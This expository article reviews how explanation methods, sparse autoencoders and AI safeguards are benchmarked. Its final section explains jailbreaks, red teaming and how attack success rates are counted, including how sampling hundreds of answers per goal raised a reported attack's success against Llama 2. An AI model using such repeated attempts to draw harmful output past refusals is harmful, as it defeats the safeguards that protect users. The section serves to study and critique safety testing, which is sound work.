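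Duan and colleagues also tested a proposed repair, *ROAD* ("remove and debias"), which fills each gap with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels so that the gap's shape reveals less about what was there. In tests on two datasets with two similar networks, its developers had found that this made the two removal orders agree. On four of Meta-Rank's test cases, however, no correlation between rankings exceeded 0.8, so ROAD did no better than simply removing the pixels. Four cases are few, and most pairs of cases differ in both network and dataset, which ROAD was not designed to correct for. But two pairs differ only in removal order, and ROAD should have helped with those.

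Since no single setting is representative, Meta-Rank combines all 26. For each pair of methods p and q, it takes the share P of test cases in which p beats q, and looks for scores κ that satisfy

κ(p) − κ(q) = log( P / (1 − P) )

for all 28 pairs. Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, comes first with 2.32. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one, follows with 2.07, and DeepLIFT with 1.08. Deconvolution is last with −3.97. The gap between the top two corresponds to winning about 56% of test cases, which is hardly a difference. The scores also depend on which cases happen to be in the collection. Ten of the 26 use satellite images, because Duan and colleagues trained five networks on that dataset, so satellite images carry 38% of the weight and scenes only 15%.

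### Metrics that contradict each other

Lukas Klein and colleagues were more concerned about the choice of metrics, since most comparisons use only one or two per quality. Their benchmark LATEC, from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, evaluates 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics. Eleven measure faithfulness (whether the explanation reflects what the model does), six measure robustness (whether it stays the same under small changes), and three measure complexity (whether it is concise). The inputs are ordinary images, three-dimensional volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds, which represent an object's surface as points in space. Each type of input has three datasets and three networks, which gives 7,560 combinations in total.

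Klein and colleagues look for conflicts between metrics by comparing the ranks that all the metrics for the same quality give one method on one network and one dataset. Metrics that agree give similar ranks, while metrics with nothing in common give ranks that vary like random draws, with a standard deviation of about 4.9 places when 17 methods compete. They then use Levene's test, which compares variances, to check whether the actual ranks vary significantly less than random ones.

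On images, they did so in only about half of the cases. The share was 44% for faithfulness, 40% for robustness and 100% for complexity. It also varied by explanation method, from 89% for KernelSHAP, which the metrics mostly agree is bad, to 26% for DeepLIFT. The choice of network or dataset made little difference.

The test does not prove that the metrics conflict in the other half, because moderate agreement among six or eleven ranks can easily fail to reach significance. But some of the ranks on images contradict each other outright. These are four of the faithfulness metrics:

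| Method | Region Perturbation | IROF | ROAD | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP Attention | 1 | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| LRP | 15 | 11 | 16 | 1 |
| DeepSHAP | 4 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Expected Gradients | 8 | 9 | 7 | 11 |

LRP Attention, a variant of LRP for transformer networks, ranks first on Region Perturbation and second to last on IROF, although both metrics remove whole regions of the image. Sufficiency here tests whether images with similar maps also get the same prediction. Across all 17 methods, the Sufficiency and ROAD rankings have a correlation (rho) of −0.74. Two researchers looking for the most faithful method would therefore make nearly opposite recommendations if one used only ROAD and the other only Sufficiency.

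The three complexity metrics always agree, but they may be the least useful of all. They rate Grad-CAM's maps and most attention maps as complex, even though Klein and colleagues find such maps more localized and less noisy to look at. All three metrics share a flaw: they treat every pixel separately and reward a method for highlighting as few pixels as possible. This is why they agree, and probably why they rate these maps as complex.

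LATEC deals with the conflicts by keeping the metrics apart for as long as possible:

1. For each metric, standardize the scores and take each method's median on every combination of network and dataset.
2. Average these medians over the networks and datasets for one type of input.
3. Rank the methods on each metric separately.
4. For each quality, report the mean, the median and the standard deviation of a method's ranks.
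5. Trust a high or low mean rank if the standard deviation is small. Otherwise, look at the individual metrics.

Using ranks prevents a metric with very large values from dominating the others. But ranks also hide how far apart two methods are, so a tiny difference can count as much as a large one.

Klein and colleagues single out Expected Gradients as consistently among the best methods for faithfulness and robustness. It resembles Integrated Gradients but averages over many reference images, so that nobody has to pick one. By mean rank, it takes these places in LATEC's tables:

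| Input | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (17 methods) | 2 | 1 | 17 |
| Volumes (17 methods) | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Point clouds (14 methods) | 8 (tied) | 8 | 11 |

The recommendation is reasonable for images and volumes, but on point clouds the method is only average.

None of the 18 related studies that Klein and colleagues list had tested Expected Gradients. They call the omission surprising but do not explain it. Each of those studies compared between two and eleven methods, so most methods are missing from most of them. Gevaert and colleagues, whose study is not among the 18, included Expected Gradients in 2022.

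### Where the two benchmarks agree

Klein and colleagues also report that rankings usually transfer well between datasets and networks, which seems to contradict Meta-Rank's result. The two exceptions they mention are Grad-CAM and its relatives, whose rankings vary between networks, and LRP, which does worse on transformers and needs different rules for them.

The two studies may differ because LATEC analyses many metrics together, which evens out some of the fluctuations, while each comparison in Meta-Rank uses a single score per method. Meta-Rank's eight methods are also closely related, since all send a signal backwards through the network, so their order may change easily. LATEC includes methods such as LIME that do badly on almost any image. Neither study tested whether these factors explain the difference.

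Six methods appear in both benchmarks. Meta-Rank's order is Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, plain gradients, LRP, Guided Backpropagation. LATEC's order for faithfulness on images is Input×Gradient, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, plain gradients, LRP. The same three methods lead both rankings, and Spearman's rho is 0.77. Two random orders of six methods would agree this well only about one time in twenty. The benchmarks share two datasets and some metrics, so they aren't fully independent, but the overall rankings seem more stable than individual test cases suggest. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) also found that methods mostly rank alike under metrics that measure the same property.

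Rankings of explanation methods differ between types of input. LIME has the worst mean rank for faithfulness on images and the best on point clouds. It has to divide an image into regions before hiding them, and Klein and colleagues note that its performance depends strongly on how well this division suits the image.

### One metric in four programs

Most researchers don't program these metrics themselves but use a toolkit, a software package with ready-made versions. Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, surveyed 17 toolkits containing 86 metrics. They then checked whether the most widely available one, Infidelity, gives the same result everywhere. They explained a network's prediction for one handwritten digit with three methods, and scored the maps with the original code and three toolkits at their default settings:

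| Software | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |

GradientShap is another name for Expected Gradients. A lower Infidelity score is better, but scores differ between programs by a factor of up to half a million because each program changes the image differently by default. If one paper reports an Infidelity of 3 and another reports 6,000, the second paper's method may still be better.

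The three methods rank in the same order in all four programs, which is encouraging, although one image is little evidence. The gaps between their scores vary widely. Plain gradients score about eight times worse than Integrated Gradients in the original code, over 200 times worse in Quantus, and 1.3 times worse in Captum. Le and colleagues recommend comparing values only within one toolkit and reporting its version and settings.

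Toolkits also influence what researchers measure. Le and colleagues sorted the 86 metrics by twelve aspects of a good explanation and found five aspects that no toolkit covers, including relevance to the user's needs. A large study that takes its metrics from toolkits will have the same gaps.

### Testing the metrics with meaningless maps

A benchmark can show that one method scores higher than another without showing that either is good. *XAI-Units* (2025), which proposes unit tests for explanation methods, makes this point about most existing metrics. One way to check the metrics themselves is to apply them to explanation maps that should score badly.

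In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues ran 14 metrics on nine real methods and three dummies that don't use the network: random noise, an edge detector, and the same round blob in the middle of every image. They tested two networks on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10, with 2,000 images from each dataset.

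| Quality | What a good metric should do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity (3 metrics) | Rank the large blob badly | As expected |
| Randomization (2) | Rank the edge detector and the blob badly | As expected, but noise mostly ranked well |
| Robustness (3) | Rank the blob well and the other two badly | One metric ranked the edge detector among the best |
| Faithfulness (6) | Rank all three badly | No metric did so on every network and dataset |

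One of the two randomization metrics is a version of the parameter randomization test, and the other checks whether the map changes when someone asks about a different class. A map of random noise changes every time, so it scores well, a weakness that *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* also notes. Such a test therefore rules out maps that ignore the model and never change, but not maps that are just noise.

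The failure of the faithfulness metrics is more serious because researchers use them most. Pixel Flipping, another name for Deletion, gave random noise a good rank with one of the networks, probably because the network was responding to the speckle that scattered removals leave behind. Another metric ranked the blob best on one dataset and worst on the other. Unlike random noise, the blob is a slightly unfair test, because photographers tend to put the main object in the middle, where the blob may really cover the important pixels.

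Stassin and colleagues also replaced the removed pixels with black, white and two kinds of random values. They compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of method pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau stayed above 0.85 throughout for only one faithfulness metric, which removes whole patches. For Pixel Flipping, tau sometimes fell below 0.2, which means that switching from one replacement to another reversed the order of at least 40% of pairs.

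Gevaert and colleagues found much more agreement between replacements, but they again compared images rather than methods, and they used milder replacements, such as blurring. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) supports Stassin and colleagues with theoretical arguments and examples of why the ranking under Deletion and Insertion depends heavily on the replacement. Gevaert and colleagues suggest picking one sensible replacement in advance, while Stassin and colleagues suggest using several, which is safer for ranking methods.

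### Choices that remain in a uniform study

Large studies solve part of the problem. When a study tests every method on the same images with the same version of each metric, nobody can gain an advantage by choosing a convenient setting or leaving out a strong competitor. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which compares attribution methods on convolutional networks and vision transformers, fixes all its settings in Quantus for this reason. It argues that the remaining differences must then reflect the networks rather than arbitrary choices. This claim is too strong, because a fixed setting is still a choice. If black pixels produce a different ranking from white ones, using black for every method doesn't make the resulting ranking right.

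The weights are also a choice. LATEC does not name an overall winner, but its tables make it easy to calculate one. For images, three simple ways of averaging the ranks give three different winners:

| What counts equally | Winner | Place of Expected Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness and robustness | Expected Gradients | 1 |
| All 20 metrics | DeepSHAP | 2 |
| Faithfulness, robustness and complexity | DeepLIFT | 10 |

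The doubts about the complexity metrics make the third option hard to recommend, although someone who knew only the names of the three qualities might well consider it the fairest.

*VARSHAP* (2025) shows how such choices return when others reuse a benchmark. It evaluates a new attribution method with a framework modeled on LATEC, using nine of LATEC's 20 metrics, three for each quality. VARSHAP and KernelSHAP rank highest, whereas in LATEC KernelSHAP is second to last for faithfulness on images. A likely reason is that the paper compares only methods that don't need access to the inside of a model, which excludes Expected Gradients and most of the other strong competitors. The selection of metrics matters too, and there are 3,300 ways to pick three of LATEC's eleven faithfulness metrics and three of its six robustness metrics. Nothing indicates that VARSHAP's developers tried several selections,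 but the citation of a neutral benchmark doesn't guarantee that the comparison was neutral.

Defenders of large studies can reply that the studies don't need to settle the weights, because a public table lets users choose their own. Klein and colleagues have released about 327,000 maps and 378,000 scores. A hospital that works with three-dimensional scans can ignore the results for photographs and drop the complexity metrics. A public table is an improvement over a paper that reports two metrics its authors chose, and it also lets critics recalculate a published ranking.

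The reply works best for users who know what they need before they look at the table. Users who don't are in the same position as a researcher who picks a metric after seeing the results. Users also need to know whether a metric measures what it is named for, and they can't learn that from a table of scores. LATEC contains no dummy maps, for example, so its users can't see which of its metrics would give noise a high score.

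Benchmarks often run each method only with its own usual baseline, so users cannot look up how the choice of baseline affects the results. The lead of Expected Gradients over Integrated Gradients on images may therefore partly reflect the choice of reference images, which is the main difference between the two methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that before anyone reports a disagreement between two methods, they check that both explain the same output, compare the baselines, and measure how much of the difference is approximation error.

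*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) criticizes the toolkits Quantus and OpenXAI for treating the model as fixed. A bank or hospital often has several models that predict equally well, and their explanations can differ even when the explanation method is the same. The paper proposes a score for the consistency of explanations across such models. Dembinsky and colleagues chose not to treat this consistency as a mark of a good explanation, because two models can reach the same prediction for different reasons, and a faithful method should then give different explanations.

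## Sparse autoencoders and an audit of their standard benchmark

An attribution map shows which parts of an input influenced a model's output, but not what the model represents internally. A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and updates the list layer by layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, this is because the model represents far more concepts than the list has numbers. Under this hypothesis, each concept, or *feature*, has a direction (a pattern across the whole list), and the model adds up the directions of the few features that apply.

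A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that tries to undo this addition. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list z, whose entries are the *latents*. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations from the latents:

z = ReLU(W_enc × x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec × z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. Training keeps x̂ close to x while allowing only a small number of latents to be active, typically 20 to 200 out of tens of thousands. Ideally, each latent then matches one feature. A researcher who saw an active "dentist" latent would know that the model is representing something about dentists, and could switch the latent off to see what changes.

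Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so researchers can't check directly whether an SAE has found them. Most have instead compared SAEs by how accurately they rebuild the activations with a given number of active latents. But an SAE with unlimited latents could reserve one for every list of activations it sees, and so rebuild each list perfectly with a single active latent without explaining anything. Using few active latents also encourages *absorption*. Since every pig is a mammal, an SAE can represent a pig with one active latent instead of two by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig". A researcher who relies on the second latent to find mammals will miss the pigs.

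### What SAEBench measures

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) brings together eight metrics because most work on SAEs was optimizing reconstruction and sparsity, and the practical benefit of doing so was unclear. It tests more than 200 SAEs of seven architectures. The metrics are meant to capture an SAE's general quality, except for those that measure reconstruction, absorption and the removal of dangerous knowledge.

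*Sparse probing* tests whether a few latents are enough to recognize a concept, such as French text. It picks the k latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a simple classifier, or *probe*, on those latents alone and reports its accuracy on new texts. The original version uses five datasets. *Sae-probes*, a later addition to SAEBench, uses 113 and tunes each probe more carefully.

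*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The probe learns to use gender as well as profession. SCR sets the N latents most associated with gender to zero and tests the probe on balanced data:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

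If the accuracy rises from 60% to 70% and an unbiased probe reaches 95%, SCR is 10/35, or 0.29.

*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) trains one probe for each of several classes, such as different professions. It removes the N latents that matter most for one class and compares the damage:

TPP = drop in that class's accuracy − average drop in the other classes' accuracy

SAEBench averages this over the classes. A high score means that each class has latents of its own.

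In *automated interpretation*, or autointerp, a language model describes a latent from texts that activate it. A language model then uses the description to predict which of 14 other texts activate the latent. Ten of the 14 are random texts, most of which don't activate it. A model that always answered "no" would therefore be right about 71% of the time, so only scores above roughly that level are meaningful.

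*RAVEL* tests whether latents can change one fact without changing others. It copies latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan (the *cause* score) and still gives French as the language spoken in Paris (the *isolation* score). The *disentanglement* score is the average of the two.

Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with better reconstruction did not reliably score better on the other metrics. *Matryoshka* SAEs, which nest smaller SAEs inside a larger one, were slightly worse at reconstruction than two of the alternatives but came first on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Their lead on SCR and absorption was around 30–40%. The SCR lead did not appear in tests on Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, perhaps because that model represents concepts such as professions less clearly. Karvonen and colleagues advise against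 combining the metrics into a single score, since any weights would be arbitrary.

### Five runs on the same SAE

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked how far researchers can trust these scores. The first test ran each metric five times on the same SAE, a published one for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents. Only the random seed changed, which affects choices such as which latents autointerp samples, so any difference between the five scores is noise. The *coefficient of variation* measures this noise as the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean.

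| Metric | Coefficient of variation | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.2% | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.2% | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.2% | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.3% | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.5% | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 1.2% | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
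| RAVEL cause | 2.8% | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 2.8% | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 4.4% | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 6.2% | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 23% | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column answers a practical question. If a researcher runs a metric once on each of two SAEs, how far apart must the scores be before the difference is unlikely to be noise? If each score has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. With σ known exactly, 95% of differences between equally good SAEs would be smaller than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ. But Chanin had to estimate σ from five runs, and an estimate s from so few runs could easily be too low. The t-distribution allows for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.776, which gives

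smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 × s

For sae-probes with five latents, the smallest reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.002, or about 0.008. If one SAE scores 0.800 and another 0.805, a researcher can't tell which is better, but if the second scored 0.810, the difference would be large enough. For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.021, or about 0.083, almost as much as the average score of 0.094. To be reliably better than an SAE with that average score, another SAE would have to score above 0.177, nearly double.

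Averaging more runs of each SAE helps. By Chanin's formula, three runs lower the multiplier from 3.93 to about 2.3, and five lower it to about 1.5. (The paper gives 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from its formula.) Chanin repeated the noise test on three other SAEs, including ones for GPT-2 and Llama models, and found a similar pattern. The standard deviations differed by up to a factor of about two, so the table is only a rough guide for other SAEs.

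RAVEL's disentanglement score is steady because it averages two scores, cause and isolation, whose noise cancels out. Each has a standard deviation of almost 0.02, but their average has one of only 0.001, so one score must go up when the other goes down. Someone who mainly cares whether an edit works needs the cause score, and its smallest reliable difference is 0.075.

Passing this test does not make a metric valid. SCR with ten latents gives the 65,000-latent SAE a score of 0.174 and a smaller SAE from the same series a score of 0.287. The gap is more than three times the smallest reliable difference, so it would almost certainly reappear in a second run, but that does not show that the smaller SAE is better.

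### Scores that fall during training

For the second test, Chanin trained two BatchTopK SAEs (a common architecture) and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each, and scored 28 snapshots of each. Training should improve an SAE, so a good metric should rise.

Most metrics improved with longer training, but SCR and TPP fell with 500 latents removed. TPP fell for all four SAEs with 50 or more latents removed, and rose for all four with ten or fewer. A researcher could therefore use TPP to argue either that longer training helps or that it hurts. SCR with ten latents, its usual setting, fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. For one of them the trend was −0.065 per billion tokens, a total drop of about 0.09 over the run, which is roughly three times the smallest reliable difference in the table.

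Training may really make an SAE worse at what SCR measures. If the SAE gradually splits a broad "gender" latent into several narrower ones, removing ten latents will remove less of the concept. Karvonen and colleagues suspect similar splitting where larger SAEs do worse on SCR. Splitting could explain a decline at ten latents, but it is less convincing at 500, which should be enough to include most of the narrower latents.

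Chanin also divided the spread in scores among the four SAEs by how much each SAE's score varied between snapshots. This ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.8 to 4.2 for ordinary sparse probing, and only 1.8 for autointerp. Reconstruction error therefore separates SAEs best, but SAEBench's developers wanted to move beyond it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows that SAEs with equal reconstruction error can differ widely in how many true features they find. In its test on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, SAEs of four architectures each explained 71% of the variance, but one found 43% of the true features and the other three only 7–9%.

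Researchers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike than BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Chanin therefore trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differ only in the number of nested sizes sampled at each training step, using three random seeds for each. The rankings from different metrics had an average correlation (Spearman's rho) of 0.44 on the four very different SAEs. On the four similar ones, it was 0.08, so the metrics barely agreed, much like many pairs of attribution metrics. The rankings from sparse probing with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4.

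The three seeds make it possible to split the variation in a score into differences between versions, between seeds, and between snapshots. For sparse probing with one latent, 71% of the variation came from the seed and 5% from the version. The version accounted for more than 20% of the variation, the level Chanin required for reliable evidence, in only seven of 34 scores: four reconstruction metrics, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL disentanglement. The smallest reliable differences in the table don't include this training noise. They can show that one particular SAE scores higher than another, but showing that one architecture is better requires several trained copies of each.

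For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP with ten latents, each of the three seeds had a different winner. That is fewer than chance would produce. If every winner were random, all three seeds would disagree 3/4 × 2/4 = 37.5% of the time, or on about 13 of the 34 scores. The result illustrates what can go wrong with a single seed, but it is not additional evidence against these metrics, as Chanin acknowledges.

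The four versions may also be about equally good, in which case even a perfect metric could not rank them consistently. They differ in reconstruction, where their order was the same for all three seeds, but their latents may still match the model's features equally well.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) gives another reason to train several copies. When computing power is limited, reconstruction can appear to have stopped improving while SAEs trained from different seeds still have directions barely more alike than random ones.

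### Artificial activations with known features

The third test is the only one that compares the metrics with ground truth. It uses a synthetic model from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, which replaces the language model with a program that generates activations:

1. Define 16,384 features, each with a random direction. Arrange about two thirds of them in hierarchies, so that a specific feature can only be active if its more general parent is.
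2. For each sample, choose which features are active. A few features are common and most are rare.
3. Give each active feature a random strength and add up the directions.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five architectures on these activations without giving them the true features. Two scores measure how well each SAE recovered those features. The *direction match* pairs latents with true features and averages how closely their directions agree. The *firing match* measures whether latents are active at the same times as their corresponding features.

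Chanin built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP for this setting. A probing task, for instance, is to tell whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether some combination of features is. A useful metric should rank the 35 SAEs in a similar order to at least one of the two true scores. These are the rank correlations:

| Metric | Latents used | With direction match | With firing match |
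|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 1 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 100 | 0.46 | −0.57 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

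Sparse probing does best, but it can't distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, almost every SAE recognized single features with over 99% accuracy, although their direction matches ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP with ten latents doesn't correlate with the direction match and correlates clearly negatively with the firing match. With 500 latents, its correlation with the direction match is 0.60. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumes that they learn roughly the 4,096 most common features, and uses the rarer ones as a control. TPP scores for these rarer features correlate even more strongly with the direction match, at 0.71, so TPP doesn't simply measure how well an SAE separates the features it has learned.

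SCR with ten latents reaches 0.65, but it ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin built by hand from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 50 or more latents, better SAEs tend to get lower SCR scores. The results also depend on the batch size used to train the probe, which few readers would check. In a comparison that also included the perfect SAE and three deliberately damaged ones, increasing the batch size from 16 to 64 lowered SCR's correlation with the direction match from 0.79 to 0.54.

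Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the synthetic model. SCR's correlation with the direction match ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, which Chanin counts as a further failure. This is weak evidence because each variant had only five trained SAEs, and random rankings of five items produce correlations with a standard deviation of 0.5. Sparse probing's correlation varied just as much, from 1.00 to 0.00. Chanin attributes the 0.00 to an unusual relationship between the direction match and the number of active latents, but doesn't make a similar allowance for SCR.

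The test with artificial features could not include Autointerp or RAVEL, because such features have no meaning in words and there is no language model to edit. It covered sae-probes only indirectly, because that metric's 113 datasets contain real text. The evidence that sae-probes measures the right thing comes from its similarity to sparse probing.

### Which metrics to use

Chanin recommends reporting the reconstruction metrics, sae-probes, sparse probing, autointerp and RAVEL disentanglement, and avoiding SCR and TPP. The case against TPP is strong because, at its usual setting of ten latents, it is very noisy (a coefficient of variation of 39%) and doesn't track the true scores, although it does rise during training. The case against SCR is strong at 50 or more latents but weaker at small numbers. SAEBench used 20 latents for its main results and had already reported that the differences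 between architectures held from 5 to 50 latents but not at 500.

Another of Chanin's experiments shows a drawback of dropping both metrics. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B so that every latent got the direction of some other latent, which makes the SAE useless for changing a model's behavior. A second control had random weights but the same number of active latents.

| Metric | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
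|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Autointerp and both kinds of probing use only the encoder, so the shuffled SAE scores as well on them as the original. SCR and RAVEL detect the damage easily. TPP's score drops too little to be reliable under Chanin's formula for three runs. Without SCR, only reconstruction and RAVEL remain as checks on the decoder, and SAEBench's version of RAVEL works only with Gemma-2-2B.

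Even a high RAVEL score may not show that training has found meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which some parts had to stay random or close to their random starting values, and compared them with fully trained ones. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. These results are a serious warning against treating high scores as proof of success. But one restricted type was less limited than "random" suggests, because its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees from where they started, which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space with thousands of dimensions.

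Autointerp has a different weakness, which is that the scores of individual latents vary between runs even though the average over 1,000 latents is steady. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same latents repeatedly while changing the example texts, the text collection, the model that wrote the descriptions, and the wording. Together, these choices caused more variation than the SAE's architecture did. Detection, the type of autointerp that SAEBench uses, was the most stable of the four types tested. Even so, with new examples from the same text collection, the ten highest-scoring latents overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. Researchers can use the average to compare SAEs, but they can't reliably identify the most interpretable latents from a single run.

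These problems matter most when researchers want to detect small differences. Chanin describes progress on SAEs as a series of small changes that each rely on these metrics, but doesn't count how many published improvements fall below the smallest reliable difference. If most do, many papers may have reported noise as improvement. Claims of larger improvements are less likely to be wrong for this reason. For example, the lead of Matryoshka SAEs also appeared on sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption, although Chanin did not audit absorption.

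The audit's training tests cover only 16 SAEs on a single language model, with one seed for each of the four very different SAEs. Its ground-truth test assumes that activations are sums of feature directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their synthetic model as a minimum test for SAEs, because an architecture that fails when this assumption holds is unlikely to succeed on a real model. This reasoning doesn't apply to metrics, since SCR could fail on random directions and still work on the professions and genders for which Karvonen and colleagues designed it.

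Chanin, who worked on the absorption metric, is a co-author of SAEBench, and the other co-authors do not appear to have published a reply. Some of the criticism was already in the original paper, which described sparse probing as a poor way to tell architectures apart and reported that SAEs trained on a language model with random weights scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the finished model. Karvonen and colleagues cautioned against treating this as a flaw in TPP, because probes start from a much lower accuracy on the random model and TPP was only meant for comparing SAEs on the same model. That defence doesn't cover Chanin's training test, in which the language model stayed the same and TPP still fell at 50 latents or more.

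## Attack success rates in tests of model safeguards

Companies that release language models mostly test their safeguards by sending the models harmful requests and checking whether they refuse. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, and *red teaming* means attacking a system to find such weaknesses. The usual score is the *attack success rate* (ASR). Developers use it to show that one model is safer than another or that a new safeguard works, and researchers use it to show that their attack beats earlier ones.

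### What the rate counts

A test starts from a list of *goals*, which are harmful requests, such as a request for a phishing email. An attack alters the request or the model's settings, and each answer it obtains counts as one *attempt*. A *judge* then decides whether the answer is a success. The judge can be a person, a list of phrases to search for, or another language model. The attack success rate (ASR) is normally the share of goals achieved, not the share of attempts that succeed. In some tests, a goal counts as achieved if one attempt out of hundreds succeeds.

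Suppose testers try three versions of an attack once on each of ten goals. Version A works on goals 1 to 4, version B on goals 3 to 6, and version C only on goal 7.

| Rule | ASR |
|---|---|
| Average of the three versions | 30% |
| Best single version | 40% |
| At least one version works | 70% |

All three figures come from the same nine successes. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers calculate success rates by different rules and have no agreed names for them. "Top-1" refers to the kind of figure that is 40% here in one well-known paper, and to the kind that is 70% in another. The result also depends on whether the testers tuned the attack on the same goals they used to score it. If they picked version A because it did best on these ten goals, it will probably do a little worse on ten new ones.

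### 392 chances against one

An ASR estimates an underlying quantity, its estimand, and a claim that one attack is better than another is about the estimands. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough for a meaningful comparison. *Conceptual coherence* requires the two estimands to be comparable, and *measurement validity* requires each rate to be a valid measurement of its estimand. To check the first condition, a reader needs to know what counts as a success, which population of goals the test represents, what attackers know and can change, and what resources they have, but many papers leave out some of this information.

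Their main example comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who reported an ASR of 0.89 for their own attack on a version of Meta's Llama 2 and 0.31 for an older attack called GCG. For their own attack, Huang and colleagues drew eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per goal. A scoring program picked the most promising answer, and the judge decided whether it succeeded. For GCG, they drew one answer per goal.

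The first figure therefore estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 answers succeeds, and the second how often a single answer does. If each answer has only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98

The newer attack may still be better, but these two figures don't establish that. Counting an attack as successful if any of 392 attempts works is reasonable, since real attackers can try again, as long as both attacks get the same number of attempts. GCG produces 500 candidate inputs on the way to its final one, so Chouldechova and colleagues suggest trying 392 of those once each.

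To test whether Huang's settings really made the model more vulnerable, they also drew 49 answers per goal under every setting. On the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, single answers succeeded about 20% of the time under almost all settings, but the share of goals with at least one success rose steadily as the settings made the answers more random.

This can happen because different patterns of success can produce the same 20% average. If attempts always succeed on 20 out of 100 goals and never on the other 80, making 49 attempts per goal still achieves only 20% of the goals. If each attempt has a 20% chance on every goal, 49 attempts per goal achieve practically all of them. More random answers gave more goals a small chance of success, which hardly changes the average but adds up over many attempts. On the smaller version of Llama 2, single answers also succeeded noticeably more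 often as randomness increased, so the counting rule does not fully explain the result there.

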